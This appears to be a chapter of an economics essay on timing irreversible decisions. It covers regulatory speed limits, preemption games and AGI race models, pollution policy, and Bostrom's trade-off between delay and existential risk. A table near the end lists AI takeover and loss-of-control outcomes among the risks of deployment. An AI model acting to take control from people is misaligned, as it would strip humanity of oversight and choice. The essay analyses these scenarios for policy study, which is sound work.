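In an example with a single date, the regulator thinks the technology has a 60% chance of being good. The first stage brings society 1 if the technology is good and −1 if it is bad, and a second stage adds 1 or −2 respectively. The firm gets the full gain but bears only half of any loss. The regulator would take the first stage, which is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and refuse the second, which is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so she sets the cap at the first stage. Without a cap, a firm with the same information would take both stages, and society's expected gain would be zero.

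The regulator doesn't know what the firm knows. If the firm knows nothing extra, it goes up to the cap and society gets 0.2 on average. If the firm has evidence that is equally likely to put the chance of a good technology at 40% or 80%, it goes ahead either way and the average is still 0.2. If the firm knows the truth, it stops when the technology is bad, which raises society's average to 0.6. Society never does worse than 0.2 because the firm bears only half the losses, so any news bad enough to stop the firm is also bad enough for society to want it stopped.

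No other policy can guarantee more, because the firm may know no more than the regulator, and then no policy can do better than the regulator's own choice. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this holds with many dates and stages, for anything the firm might know and for any such preferences. The guarantee resembles the maxmin rule, but it covers the firm's information and motives. The regulator still needs her own probability that the technology is good.

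The guarantee can greatly reduce the benefit to society. In the example, if the firm knew the truth, society would get 1.2 without the cap, compared with 0.6 under it. A regulator who thinks firms usually know much more than she does might reasonably set a looser cap.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the policy is time-consistent, which means that at every date the regulator would still choose the same cap from that point on, given what has happened and what she has learned. Other policies can offer the same guarantee at the start without being time-consistent. For example, if she promised to pay the firm more the closer it came to the cap, she would later do better by cancelling the payments, because a worried firm would then stop sooner. The adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the guarantee.

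Going slowly can help even if nobody learns anything, because it gives researchers and legislators time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo's results still hold when they add this possibility and assume that harms become harder to fix at larger scales. They don't settle where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them.

### Which dangers can a limited release reveal?

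A limited release is good at revealing harms that affect individual users quickly. If a product injures one user in 100,000, a trial with 300,000 users has a 95% chance of producing at least one case, while a trial with 10,000 users has about a 10% chance.

Other harms depend on how many people use a technology and how everyone else reacts. Gans's examples include misinformation, job losses and disruption to education, and he notes that laboratory tests may reveal only a technology's direct effects. A small trial spread across a country has the same weakness. If one student in a hundred uses AI to write essays, schools have little reason to change their exams, so the trial would show little about what happens when every student does. A trial in all the schools of one city would probably reveal more, but it would still miss effects that take ten years to appear, unless the rest of the country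 waited that long.

A staged release protects people only if the harm appears at a scale small enough that they can still reverse the release. An AI system that could cause a disaster only if it controlled a country's power grid would pass any trial that did not give it that control. If the grid's operators could not take control back, a trial could reveal the danger only after the release had become irreversible.

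The size of a trial must also limit the damage it does. In Gans's model, a trial on a tenth of the population does a tenth of the damage. This is plausible for bad medical advice, but not for instructions for making a pathogen, since one user may be enough to cause the full damage. Even when damage is proportional to use, very large harms make trials hard to justify. If the damage were 100 instead of 3 and adoption were irreversible, even a trial on a tenth of the population that was certain to reveal the truth would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below about 5%.

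The absence of disasters is also hard to interpret. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. This is a fair point about harms that would already have shown up, but a few years without a rare disaster are only weak evidence that it won't happen. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, three years without a disaster lower the chance that it will ever happen from 20% to about 18%. If the disaster requires a more capable system than any yet in use, those years should not lower the estimate at all.

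In *Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), the firm learns only by developing the technology. When harms are rare and extreme, each step without a disaster makes the firm slightly more confident. It may stay just confident enough to continue when society, with the same information, would want it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism". A tax that rises steadily with development can then fail badly. The policy with the best guarantee is a fixed fee, no further tax up to a hard quota, and a ban beyond it. If the regulator also learns, she should move the quota as her beliefs change.

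Learning by doing also requires decision-makers to see the results. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, models an AI company that can make cheap, reversible updates or expensive changes that are harder to reverse, and that chooses how often to publish performance and safety information. The model predicts that the company will publish less just before a major release, which Buhai proposes testing against companies' release notes and safety reports. If the prediction is right, outsiders will have the least new information just before the releases that are hardest to undo, which would be a reason for regulators to require companies to report trial results.

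A government can also try to make retreat possible at a larger scale. Gans suggests funding several approaches to building AI, including ones that few companies currently use, so that people would have an alternative if the dominant approach turned out to be harmful after most of them had adopted it.

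## What is waiting worth when a rival may act first?

The owner of the valley can wait because nobody else can develop it. McDonald and Siegel modeled an opportunity that could disappear while a firm waited, but at a fixed rate unrelated to the firm's plans. A rival, however, decides when to act by guessing when others will. Preemption, which means acting early so that a rival does not act first, can eliminate the value of waiting, although rivals sometimes all wait.

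### Moving just before the other

The earlier project costs 100, and a lone firm should start it once it is worth 200. If two firms compete for it and the first to invest takes everything, neither can safely wait that long. When one firm plans to wait for 200, the other does better to invest at 199 and gain 99 than to get nothing. The first firm expects this and plans to invest at 198. The same reasoning applies at every value down to 100, where investing gains nothing and neither firm loses by coming second. The opportunity would be worth 25 to a lone firm at that point, but it is worth nothing to either rival.

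In 1985, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed this kind of race between firms adopting a new technology. The first firm moves when leading and following are worth the same, so competition eliminates the whole gain from leading. If the loser still got something worth 30, the race in the example would end at 130, where the winner also gains 30.

Steven Grenadier later combined such games with real options and found that competition erodes the option to wait, pushing firms back towards the ordinary NPV rule. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, derive a similar result for investors who know their own costs but not their rivals'. Costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 80. An investor with cost *C* and *n* rivals should invest at a value no higher than

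(*nC* + 80)/(*n* + 1).

This is the average cost of the cheapest rival, given that every rival's cost is above *C*. An investor whose cost is 50 would, if she were alone, wait until the project was worth 75 or 90, depending on how its value behaves. With one rival she should invest by the time it is worth 65, with two by 60 and with nine by 53. She keeps some profit only because her rivals probably have higher costs. An investor with a cost of 80 doesn't have that advantage and should invest as soon as she breaks even.

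The three researchers, who also ran the *Learning to wait* experiment, tested this on 72 people. Each participant first played ten rounds alone and then 25 rounds in randomly formed groups of three, which made 600 contests. Competitors invested at much lower values than people acting alone, a fall that the published version of *Preemption Games* (2010) describes as drastic. The researchers also changed how the value moved, which raised the best threshold for a lone investor from about 1.5 to 1.8 times cost. This had a large effect on people acting alone but, as predicted, no significant effect on competitors, who had to worry about each other long before the value reached those thresholds. The investor with the lowest cost usually won. Participants may have used a simpler rule than the theory's, adding about the same margin to any cost, but they lost very little by it.

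### When rivals hold back together

A firm has reason to preempt a rival only if the lead is worth having. Helen Weeds showed in 2002 that two firms competing for a patent may both delay when the patent's value is volatile and the research may fail. She compared them to marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint, a comparison Tan (2026) repeats in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

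Suppose two firms could each spend 40 on research towards a patent. By next year they will know whether the patent is worth 200 or nothing, with even odds. If both do the research, each has an even chance of winning the patent. If both start now, the patent's expected value is 100, so each firm expects to gain ½ × 100 − 40 = 10. If both wait, they do the research only if the patent is worth 200, so each expects to gain ½ × (½ × 200 − 40) = 30.

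A firm waits if its rival would notice it starting research and start at once, because it would then get 10 instead of the 30 it would get by waiting. If it could hide its research for a year and be certain to win the patent, it would expect 100 − 40 = 60, so it would start now. Each firm would also start if it expected the other to. The delay therefore depends on how quickly firms can see and respond to each other's moves.

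### A catastrophe that both sides share

Tan applies preemption to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. Two developers, which might be countries, can each deploy it. Deployment costs *I*, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the leader gets a share 1 − *S* of a prize *V*, and the follower gets *S*. If it is unsafe, both suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are

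leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The loss from catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Leading is better than following once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is. Leading has a positive value only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π), which rises with *D*.

With a cost of 1, an even chance of safety and a winner who takes everything, the thresholds are as follows.

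| Cost of catastrophe to each side | Each side deploys once the prize exceeds | Deploying has positive value for the leader above | Deploying has positive value for both sides together above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 22 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 | 202 |

If the prize is 8 and the catastrophe costs 10, the leader expects to lose 2 and the follower expects to lose 5, so each rival races to invest despite expecting a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes between 2 and 12 the "suicide region", and a worse catastrophe widens it.

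A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has a further reason to hurry. Suppose it puts its own chance of safety at 50% and its rival's at 45%. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10, it will deploy once the prize exceeds 1 instead of 2. If the loss would be 100, it will deploy even for a worthless prize, because a five-point reduction in the risk is worth 5 and deployment costs 1. Both developers may reason this way, although at most one can be right. Tan therefore expects that a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that makes everyone more afraid, would not slow the race and might speed it up.

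One proposal is to impose a liability on the leader alone. With a catastrophe costing 10, a liability of 10 raises the deployment threshold from 2 to 12, and a liability of 20 raises it to 22, the right level for both sides together. Nobody could collect after a global catastrophe, so Tan wants developers to deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. In the formula, developers pay only if the system proves unsafe. If they forfeited the deposit whether or not it did, a deposit of 10 would raise the threshold to 22. Tan accepts that no developer could deposit enough to match the losses from a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold somewhat.

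The other cure is to share the prize, perhaps through a windfall clause, which is a developer's advance commitment to give away part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studied this idea in an earlier model in which firms cut safety to win a race and so push their competitors to do the same. In Tan's model, promising the follower a quarter of the prize raises the threshold only from 2 to 4, and raising it to 22 takes a share of about 45%. The follower must also believe the promise, but Tan assumes that the winner will dominate its rival militarily and economically, and it is hard to see who would then enforce the promise.

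### What if both developers wait?

Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, where the threshold for a first strike rises with the cost of war. With the same numbers, a country would strike only if the prize exceeded 12. The payoff from acting is the same in both cases, but Tan assumes that holding back leads to peace in the standoff and to the rival's deployment in the AGI race. So the catastrophe cancels out only for a developer who expects its rival to deploy anyway, and just as dangerously.

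We can add the missing case by letting the chance of safety rise from 50% this year to 90% next year. The prize is worth 10, and a catastrophe is a loss of 10. If both developers move in the same year, each has an even chance of being the leader. The table shows one developer's expected payoff.

| | Rival deploys this year | Rival waits until next year |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy this year | −3 | −1 |
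| Wait until next year | −5 | 3 |

If the rival deploys this year, deploying is better by 2 whatever the value of *D*, which is Tan's cancellation. If the rival waits, waiting is better by 0.4 × *D*, which is 4 here, so the catastrophe matters a great deal. A developer who knew that its rival would wait would therefore wait too.

This doesn't fully restore the case for waiting, because the example makes safety jump from 50% to 90% with no chance to act in between. If safety rose a little every day, a developer could deploy the day before the agreed date and get nearly 7 as the certain leader, instead of 3 on average. Its rival would then plan to deploy a day before that, and the agreement would unravel like the wait for 200. Tan's conclusion can therefore hold even though the argument from cancellation is incomplete. To prevent the unravelling, developers would need to share the prize, bind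 themselves to the date, or be able to respond before a small head start became decisive.

Tan's thresholds also leave out the option to wait, which Tan reserves for future research, so the figure of 12 is an ordinary NPV threshold. If the prize's value changed over time like that of the project that should be worth twice its cost before investment, a lone developer facing a fixed 50% chance of safety should wait until the prize reached 24. The prospect of safety improving would be a reason to wait longer. By this measure, the race is more premature than Tan's comparison of 2 with 12 suggests.

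### A dilemma or a coordination problem?

The year before, a model from the research organisation RAND had given a more hopeful result. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. The countries have equal chances of coming first if they make the same choice, but a country that stays at normal speed while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, *x*.

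A country whose rival develops at normal speed therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating and loses *c*. Let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.25, so the gain is 20. The table shows one country's expected payoff.

| | Both normal | Accelerate alone | Stay normal while the rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cost of 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Shared cost of 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

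At a cost of 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 instead of 60. At a cost of 30, neither wants to accelerate first, but each would accelerate if it expected the other to, because it would get 30 instead of 10. This is a coordination problem in which either outcome can persist, the good one where both wait or the bad one where both accelerate.

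The shared cost cancels out here too, but only against a rival that accelerates. Against such a rival, accelerating too is better by 20 in both rows. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, and that once a race is under way the rival is already accelerating and can no longer be deterred. That may be true of a particular rival at a particular time, but it is an assumption about the rival's behaviour that does not follow from the mathematics of shared catastrophe. If the assumption is wrong, so is the prediction about warning shots. A disaster that raised both countries' estimate of *c* from 10 to 30 would make mutual restraint stable, provided each knew the other had drawn the same lesson.

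Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again each round until AGI arrives. With a shared cost of 10, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 10 if AGI arrives that round. If the chance of arrival is 10% a round, a country prefers to match its rival's restraint as long as restraint brings it about 1.1 more per round until then. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to bring 10 more. This suggests cooperation becomes harder as AGI approaches. The threat of a permanent race can also discourage cheating, but only if countries can detect the cheating, so Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

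The model generously assumes that normal development adds nothing to the shared cost, so two countries that hold back get AGI without the danger. If normal development were also dangerous, choosing it together would not make them safe.

### Models in which rivals can respond

Several models from 2026 let developers watch each other and adjust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until each stops for good. A disaster can occur only while at least one firm is still advancing, and it ends both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race ends no later than when the hazard rate of disaster equals the rate at which further progress would raise a firm's profits against an equally advanced rival.

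In one of their examples that rate is 0.8, of which 0.5 comes from taking the rival's business, and the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and rises as the technology advances. Under the formula, the race can last up to about 3.5 units of time, by which point the chance of a disaster is 78%. If the firms couldn't take business from each other, they would stop after about 1.0 unit, with a 22% chance of disaster. Doubling the hazard rate halves the limit to about 1.7 units, but the chance of disaster may still be as high as 63%. So danger restrains these firms, though not enough, contrary to Tan's result that it doesn't restrain them, because a firm that stops can expect its rival to stop too.

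The restraint depends on fast detection and trust. If firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. They will also do so if each thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can do harm, because it tempts each firm to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped.

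*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which firms can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm is ahead of safety. Firms are "pacing" when they advance no faster than safety does. The outcome depends on the hazard rate that firms face when they race. In one example, safety advances half as fast as the firms can, and a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2 while its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. The outcome in this example differs across three ranges of the hazard rate.

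- Below a hazard rate of 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Racing together makes profits grow faster by 0.5, which outweighs the danger.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but a leader that slows down alone gives up growth of 1, which is more than the danger it avoids.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

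In the middle range, firms face the coordination problem again. Secrecy makes it worse, because a firm that can hide its progress long enough builds a lasting lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators track what companies have built but not yet released. But their model makes two assumptions that real developers can't rely on: safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, and everyone can see exactly where the safe limit is.

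Public statements from two leading developers sound more like the coordination problem than the dilemma. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, replied "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These statements don't commit either company to a pause, so they are weak evidence of what either would do.

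With more than two competitors, restraint by one achieves less. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a rule on how much computing power goes into research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. Each company gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. If only one company adopted the slower pace, the others would slow only part of the way. The common rule would be unnecessary if all three published every finding immediately, since none could then get ahead.

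These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the rivalry so that the companies choose the assumed racing speed. The model therefore shows how much the race would matter if companies were racing this fast, but it is not evidence that they are. Rivalry for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

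Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a conclusion like Tan's with a different model. In it, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Such races can therefore arise without Tan's particular payoffs.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers early experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. It found that a taste for risk did not by itself explain why participants chose unsafe development. Their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also mattered. People who respond to their opponent might match restraint as well as recklessness, but players in a laboratory game are a poor guide to what a government would do if it believed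 its rival was about to win.

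## What if not acting is irreversible too?

The owner of the valley loses only a little income by leaving the land alone, but in many other decisions, waiting also destroys something that nobody can bring back. Someone who waits can lose an opportunity to a rival, an accident, a change of law or old age.

In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) call irreversible inaction the "sin of omission" and use polluted lakes as their example. After a town stops discharging sewage into a lake, algae can stay thick for years because the nutrients that feed them keep recycling. Trout may never return if a less desirable fish has taken their place.

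Suppose treating the sewage costs 3 a year, and the trout will die out unless the town treats it this year. Before next year, the town will learn whether the fishery is worth 10 or nothing, which are equally likely. It can then stop or pay for the second year of treatment that the fishery needs. If the town expected to learn nothing, it would value treatment at 5 − 6 = −1, the fishery's expected value minus the cost of two years' treatment, and would let the trout die out. Since it expects to learn the fishery's value before paying for the second year, it values treatment at ½(10 − 3) − 3 = 0.5 and treats the sewage. Learning favours acting here because the town will have a choice next year only if it treats the sewage now.

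If the contractor insists on a two-year contract for 6, treatment is worth −1 whatever the town will learn, because the town has no later decision to make if it signs or if it refuses. Fisher and Hanemann's correction for ignoring learning is the value of later information after acting minus its value after not acting. It equals 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 with yearly payments, 0 − 0 = 0 under the contract, and 0 − 2 = −2 for developing the valley. When both choices are final, later information cannot change what is done, so the ordinary NPV test is correct.

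### A sunk cost against a sunk benefit

Most pollution policy falls between these cases, since both the spending on pollution-control equipment and the pollution itself are hard to reverse. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls the equipment a sunk cost of acting, which is a reason to wait for more information, and the lasting damage avoided a "sunk benefit", which is a reason not to wait.

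In his main example, a government can pay a one-time $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. The pollutant decays by 2% a year and the interest rate is 4%. Each ton in the air now does $20 of damage a year, and this damage moves randomly with a volatility of 20%. Under the ordinary test, the government would adopt the policy once the damage exceeded $16 a ton, and at $20 the policy has an NPV of $0.5 billion. But the option to adopt it later is worth $0.78 billion, so the government should wait until the damage reaches $32 a ton.

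That is twice the ordinary threshold, the same multiple as for a firm's project with similar figures. If the pollution never decays, the multiple stays the same, but the ordinary threshold falls to about $11 and the best one to about $21, because each ton does harm for longer. Pindyck explains that adopting the policy commits society to the cost of cutting all future emissions, while a short delay adds only the emissions from that period. The result depends on that comparison. He accepts that treating the whole cost as sunk may be extreme. Also, a delay that could trigger a collapse would add far more than a few months' pollution.

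Other models of climate policy let people adjust in both directions. Pindyck (2006) reviews them in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* and explains that an irreversibility affects today's decision if it would constrain what people want to do later, under outcomes that could plausibly occur. If costs and benefits are proportional to emissions and nobody is risk-averse, the relevant limit is that emissions can't go below zero. People who might later want negative emissions therefore have a reason to emit less now.

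Charles Kolstad studied two constraints together: emissions cannot go below zero, and money spent on equipment to cut them cannot be recovered. In his two-period model of 1996, either constraint can matter, and the balance depends partly on whether the gas or the equipment lasts longer. When he added learning to a standard model of climate and the economy, only the equipment constraint mattered. Warming in that model is slow enough that people could always respond to bad news by cutting emissions a little further, and they never wanted to go below zero. The prospect of learning was therefore a reason to cut less at first. Fisher and Narain (2003) also found that sunk equipment had a stronger effect than lasting gases, but that investment in cutting emissions should rise if the gases themselves make damage more likely.

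Neither result follows from a general theorem. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) shows that even the simplest model of global warming fails Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot settle whether expecting to learn more should lower emissions today. The paper derives another condition under which it should. *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) describes the choice as depending on two thresholds, one environmental and one economic.

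One way to compare acting early with waiting is to apply Bernanke's rule to each. Acting early is a mistake if the harm proves small, which Pindyck calls the "good news principle", and waiting is a mistake if the harm proves large. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the equipment will prove useless, at a loss of 12, and a 10% chance that the pollution will prove disastrous, at a loss of 100. The expected loss is 6 from acting and 10 from waiting, so the government should act if nothing else differs, even though acting is more likely to be a mistake.

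However, a possible catastrophe is a reason to act only if acting makes it less likely. Pindyck reports a model by Clarke and Reed in which pollution may cause an event that ends all welfare. If the chance of that event rises steeply with pollution, people should pollute less. If pollution doesn't affect the chance, they should pollute more, since restraint would only save resources for a future they may not have.

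### A permit that may lapse

The valley can show how much risk of losing an option is too much. Suppose the owner holds a building permit, and if she waits, the government may cancel it with probability *q*. She would then have to leave the valley alone next period, which is worth 5 on average. If the permit survives, she learns the valley's value and chooses, which is worth 8. Waiting is worth

5 + 8(1 − *q*) + 5*q* = 13 − 3*q*.

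Developing now is worth 12, so she should wait only if *q* is below one third.

The same answer comes from setting what learning saves against what delay destroys. Learning adds 2, but only if the permit survives. Delay costs 1 in any case, and a cancelled permit costs another 1 even to an owner who would have learned nothing, because she gets 5 where she expected 6. Waiting is better if

2(1 − *q*) > 1 + *q*,

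which again gives one third. A shorter form is often easier to use:

highest acceptable *q* = (*W* − *N*)/(*W* − *L*).

Here *W* is the value of waiting if the option survives, *N* is the value of acting now and *L* is the value of waiting if the option is lost. For the valley this is (13 − 12)/(13 − 10).

The break-even probability depends heavily on what else is lost with the option. Suppose the danger is a forest fire, which would leave undeveloped land worthless but spare developed land. Waiting is worth 13 − 8*q*, and the owner should develop now if *q*, the chance of a fire, is above one in eight.

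Small yearly risks also add up. If the next period is ten years away, a 4% chance each year that the government will cancel the permit becomes about a one-in-three chance over the whole wait. At that risk, waiting and developing at once are equally good for the owner, even if 4% a year seems negligible.

### If every choice is irreversible

Someone who opposes a delay can reply that delay is irreversible too, which is literally true. In Sunstein's example, a five-year delay to an oil project in Alaska permanently removes the chance to have the oil earlier. Sunstein (2003) makes a related criticism of the strong precautionary principle, which forbids any step that might cause significant harm. He argues that since inaction also creates risks, the principle forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between.

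This is a good objection to the slogan "never do anything irreversible", but irreversibility still matters because only some losses end the choice. After five years without drilling, the oil is still in the ground and the government can still choose, whereas once a species is extinct, no later government can choose to keep it. The calculation should count the delayed oil income as a cost of waiting, and an option that may disappear as the probability of losing it times the loss.

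Irreversibility in this sense concerns flexibility, and Sunstein thinks it justifies spending more on precautions. He also describes irreversibility as a loss that differs in kind from anything received in return, but he doesn't think this conception supports any particular policy. That seems right for a choice between two grave losses. A person who dies waiting for a cure is irreplaceable, and so is a species or a civilisation, so calling the losses distinctive doesn't help us decide which to risk.

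The size of a loss also matters. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes one principle for irreversible harms, under which regulators buy an option to prevent the harm later, and another for catastrophic harms, under which they take special precautions against the worst case. He bases the second partly on the claim that people fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Many arguments about AI treat irreversible and catastrophic harms as the same, although a harm can be either one without the other.

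### What deploying or delaying advanced AI could close off

Advanced AI here means systems able to transform science and the economy, and perhaps to take power from people. Either deploying them or holding them back could have permanent results.

| Possible result | Size of the loss | How likely | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deploying:* human extinction | Total | Possible | Everyone alive and all future people |
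| *Deploying:* people lose control to AI systems | Total or nearly so, unless the systems happen to treat people well | Possible | Everyone alive and all future people |
| *Deploying:* a group uses AI to entrench its power or values | Partial, but could be very large | Possible | People alive now and later generations, for as long as it lasts |
| *Not deploying:* deaths that better medicine would have prevented | Total for each person who dies, partial for humanity | Nearly certain, if AI would speed up medicine | People alive now |
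| *Not deploying:* longer exposure to other catastrophes | Anything up to total | Possible | Everyone alive and all future people |
| *Not deploying:* the delay becomes permanent | Everything AI would have added | Possible | People alive now and all future people |

Most of the entries need qualification. Fewer people would die because of a delay if narrower or less powerful AI systems kept improving medicine in the meantime. AI might protect people from pandemics, but it might also help someone start one, so a delay can prolong exposure to one danger while postponing another. People can overthrow a regime that relies on AI as long as the regime still needs their cooperation, but entrenchment becomes irreversible if AI can replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders.

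Deaths during a delay are the one nearly certain loss here, but they don't end humanity's choice about AI, as the other five results could. The comparison is therefore between a steady loss of life among people alive now and several uncertain losses that could fall on everyone after them. The result depends heavily on how much those later people count.

### Bostrom's ten million years

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considers someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, whenever they occur. He starts with an apparently overwhelming case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, every second of delay in settling them would mean losing more than 10¹³ potential lives. If the stars' energy ran computers that simulated human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

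He then argues that safety matters far more than speed, because the stars will last for billions of years. If the future is worth about the same in each of a billion years, a delay of *d* years loses *d* billionths of it, whereas an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently cripples humanity's potential) loses nearly all of it. One percentage point off the risk is worth 1% of a billion years, which is a delay of ten million years. (Writers now often use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, as the online entry *Astronomical waste* points out, but Bostrom meant the loss from delay.)

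The argument depends on a very long future and little or no discounting, not on Bostrom's figures for the number of lives. At *The Green Book*'s initial rate of 3.5%, held constant forever, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of only about three and a half months. Bostrom says his conclusion would still hold with some discounting, but not with a lot. He notes that utilitarians usually reject discounting for moral goods, because a life matters as much whenever it is lived. Governments have other reasons to discount, such as the expectation that people will be richer, but these don't obviously apply to whether anyone exists.

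Even without discounting, the ten-million-year figure does not by itself support a long pause, because it counts only the lost time and assumes that humanity survives the delay and can still go ahead afterwards. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. That leaves roughly 7% for everything else, or about 0.7 percentage points a decade if the risk is spread evenly. If advanced AI would remove all these other dangers at once, a ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than about 0.7 points to lower the overall risk. This is a far stricter test than one based on lost time alone, although a useful delay might still pass it.

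### If people alive now come first

On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only for how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create new people wrongs nobody. Bostrom considers two cases under this view. In the first, nobody now alive will live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. Extinction would then cut about 40 years from each of the six billion lives of 2003. He calls this very important but not completely dominating, and thinks it is comparable with poverty and disease.

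In the second, some people now alive might survive into an age of enormously long and rich lives. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. These people would miss out on such lives if humanity went extinct, but also if they died of old age a year too soon, so he concludes that someone with this view should put weight on speed as well as safety.

Rough figures show how much the two versions differ. About 60 million people die each year, out of just over 8 billion. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths and give each person saved another 15 years. A year's delay would then mean losing 450 million years of life. Extinction would take 40 years from each of 8 billion people, or 320 billion years in total, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.14 percentage points. If AI would instead let everyone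 live for thousands of years, someone who died during the delay would lose nearly as much as someone who died in the catastrophe. The delay would then have to lower the risk by about 0.75 points. Models of how long a delay should last build on this trade-off.

These figures are based on the assumption that advanced AI is the only route to better medicine, so they probably overstate the harm from a delay. They also leave out people who will be born anyway but whose lives will be worse because of what happens now.

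### Finding out whether, and finding out how

A delay that turns into a permanent ban most closely resembles the owner's lapsed permit, so the break-even formula applies. Suppose a future with safe advanced AI is worth 100 and one that ends in catastrophe is worth 0. If AI deployed today has a 90% chance of being safe, deploying now is worth 90. These numbers are invented and leave out deaths during the delay.

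How much people gain by waiting depends on what they can learn. They might learn only whether AI is safe, with no way to fix it if it isn't. They would then deploy it in the 90% of cases where it is safe and do without it in the rest. Or they might learn how to make AI safer, raising its chance of being safe to 98%. The table gives the highest chance of a permanent ban at which waiting is still better.

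| What people learn by waiting | A future without advanced AI is worth 10 | A future without advanced AI is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is safe, for certain | 1.2% | 11% |
| How to raise the chance of safety to 98% | 9% | 17% |

If life without advanced AI would be worth only 10, even knowing for certain that AI is dangerous helps little, because the alternative is nearly as bad as the catastrophe. Waiting then raises the value only from 90 to 91, and a 1.2% chance of a permanent ban cancels that gain. If life without advanced AI would be worth 50, that knowledge is worth five times as much. People who doubt the value of a pause may therefore agree with its supporters about the risks from AI but disagree about how good the future could be without AI.

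"Permanent" also means different things on different views. On Bostrom's view, a ban that ends after a century is hardly a loss if humanity survives it. A ban would match extinction only if it held against every later generation, which seems unlikely unless something else, such as a collapse of civilisation or a world dictatorship, kept it in place. But most people alive today will be dead in a century, so for them such a ban is permanent. Anyone who warns that a pause could become permanent should therefore say for whom it would be permanent. Whether a pause would last too long, or fail to hold at all, is a practical question.

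### The case for keeping options open

Several philosophers base a general strategy on this asymmetry. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He recommends first reducing the risk of such a catastrophe to a low, stable level, then taking time for a "long reflection" on what to do with the future. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), advises people who are unsure what is best to build up options and learn more. He worries that whoever controls advanced AI could lock in their own values, including mistaken ones, much as earlier rulers would have done if they could.

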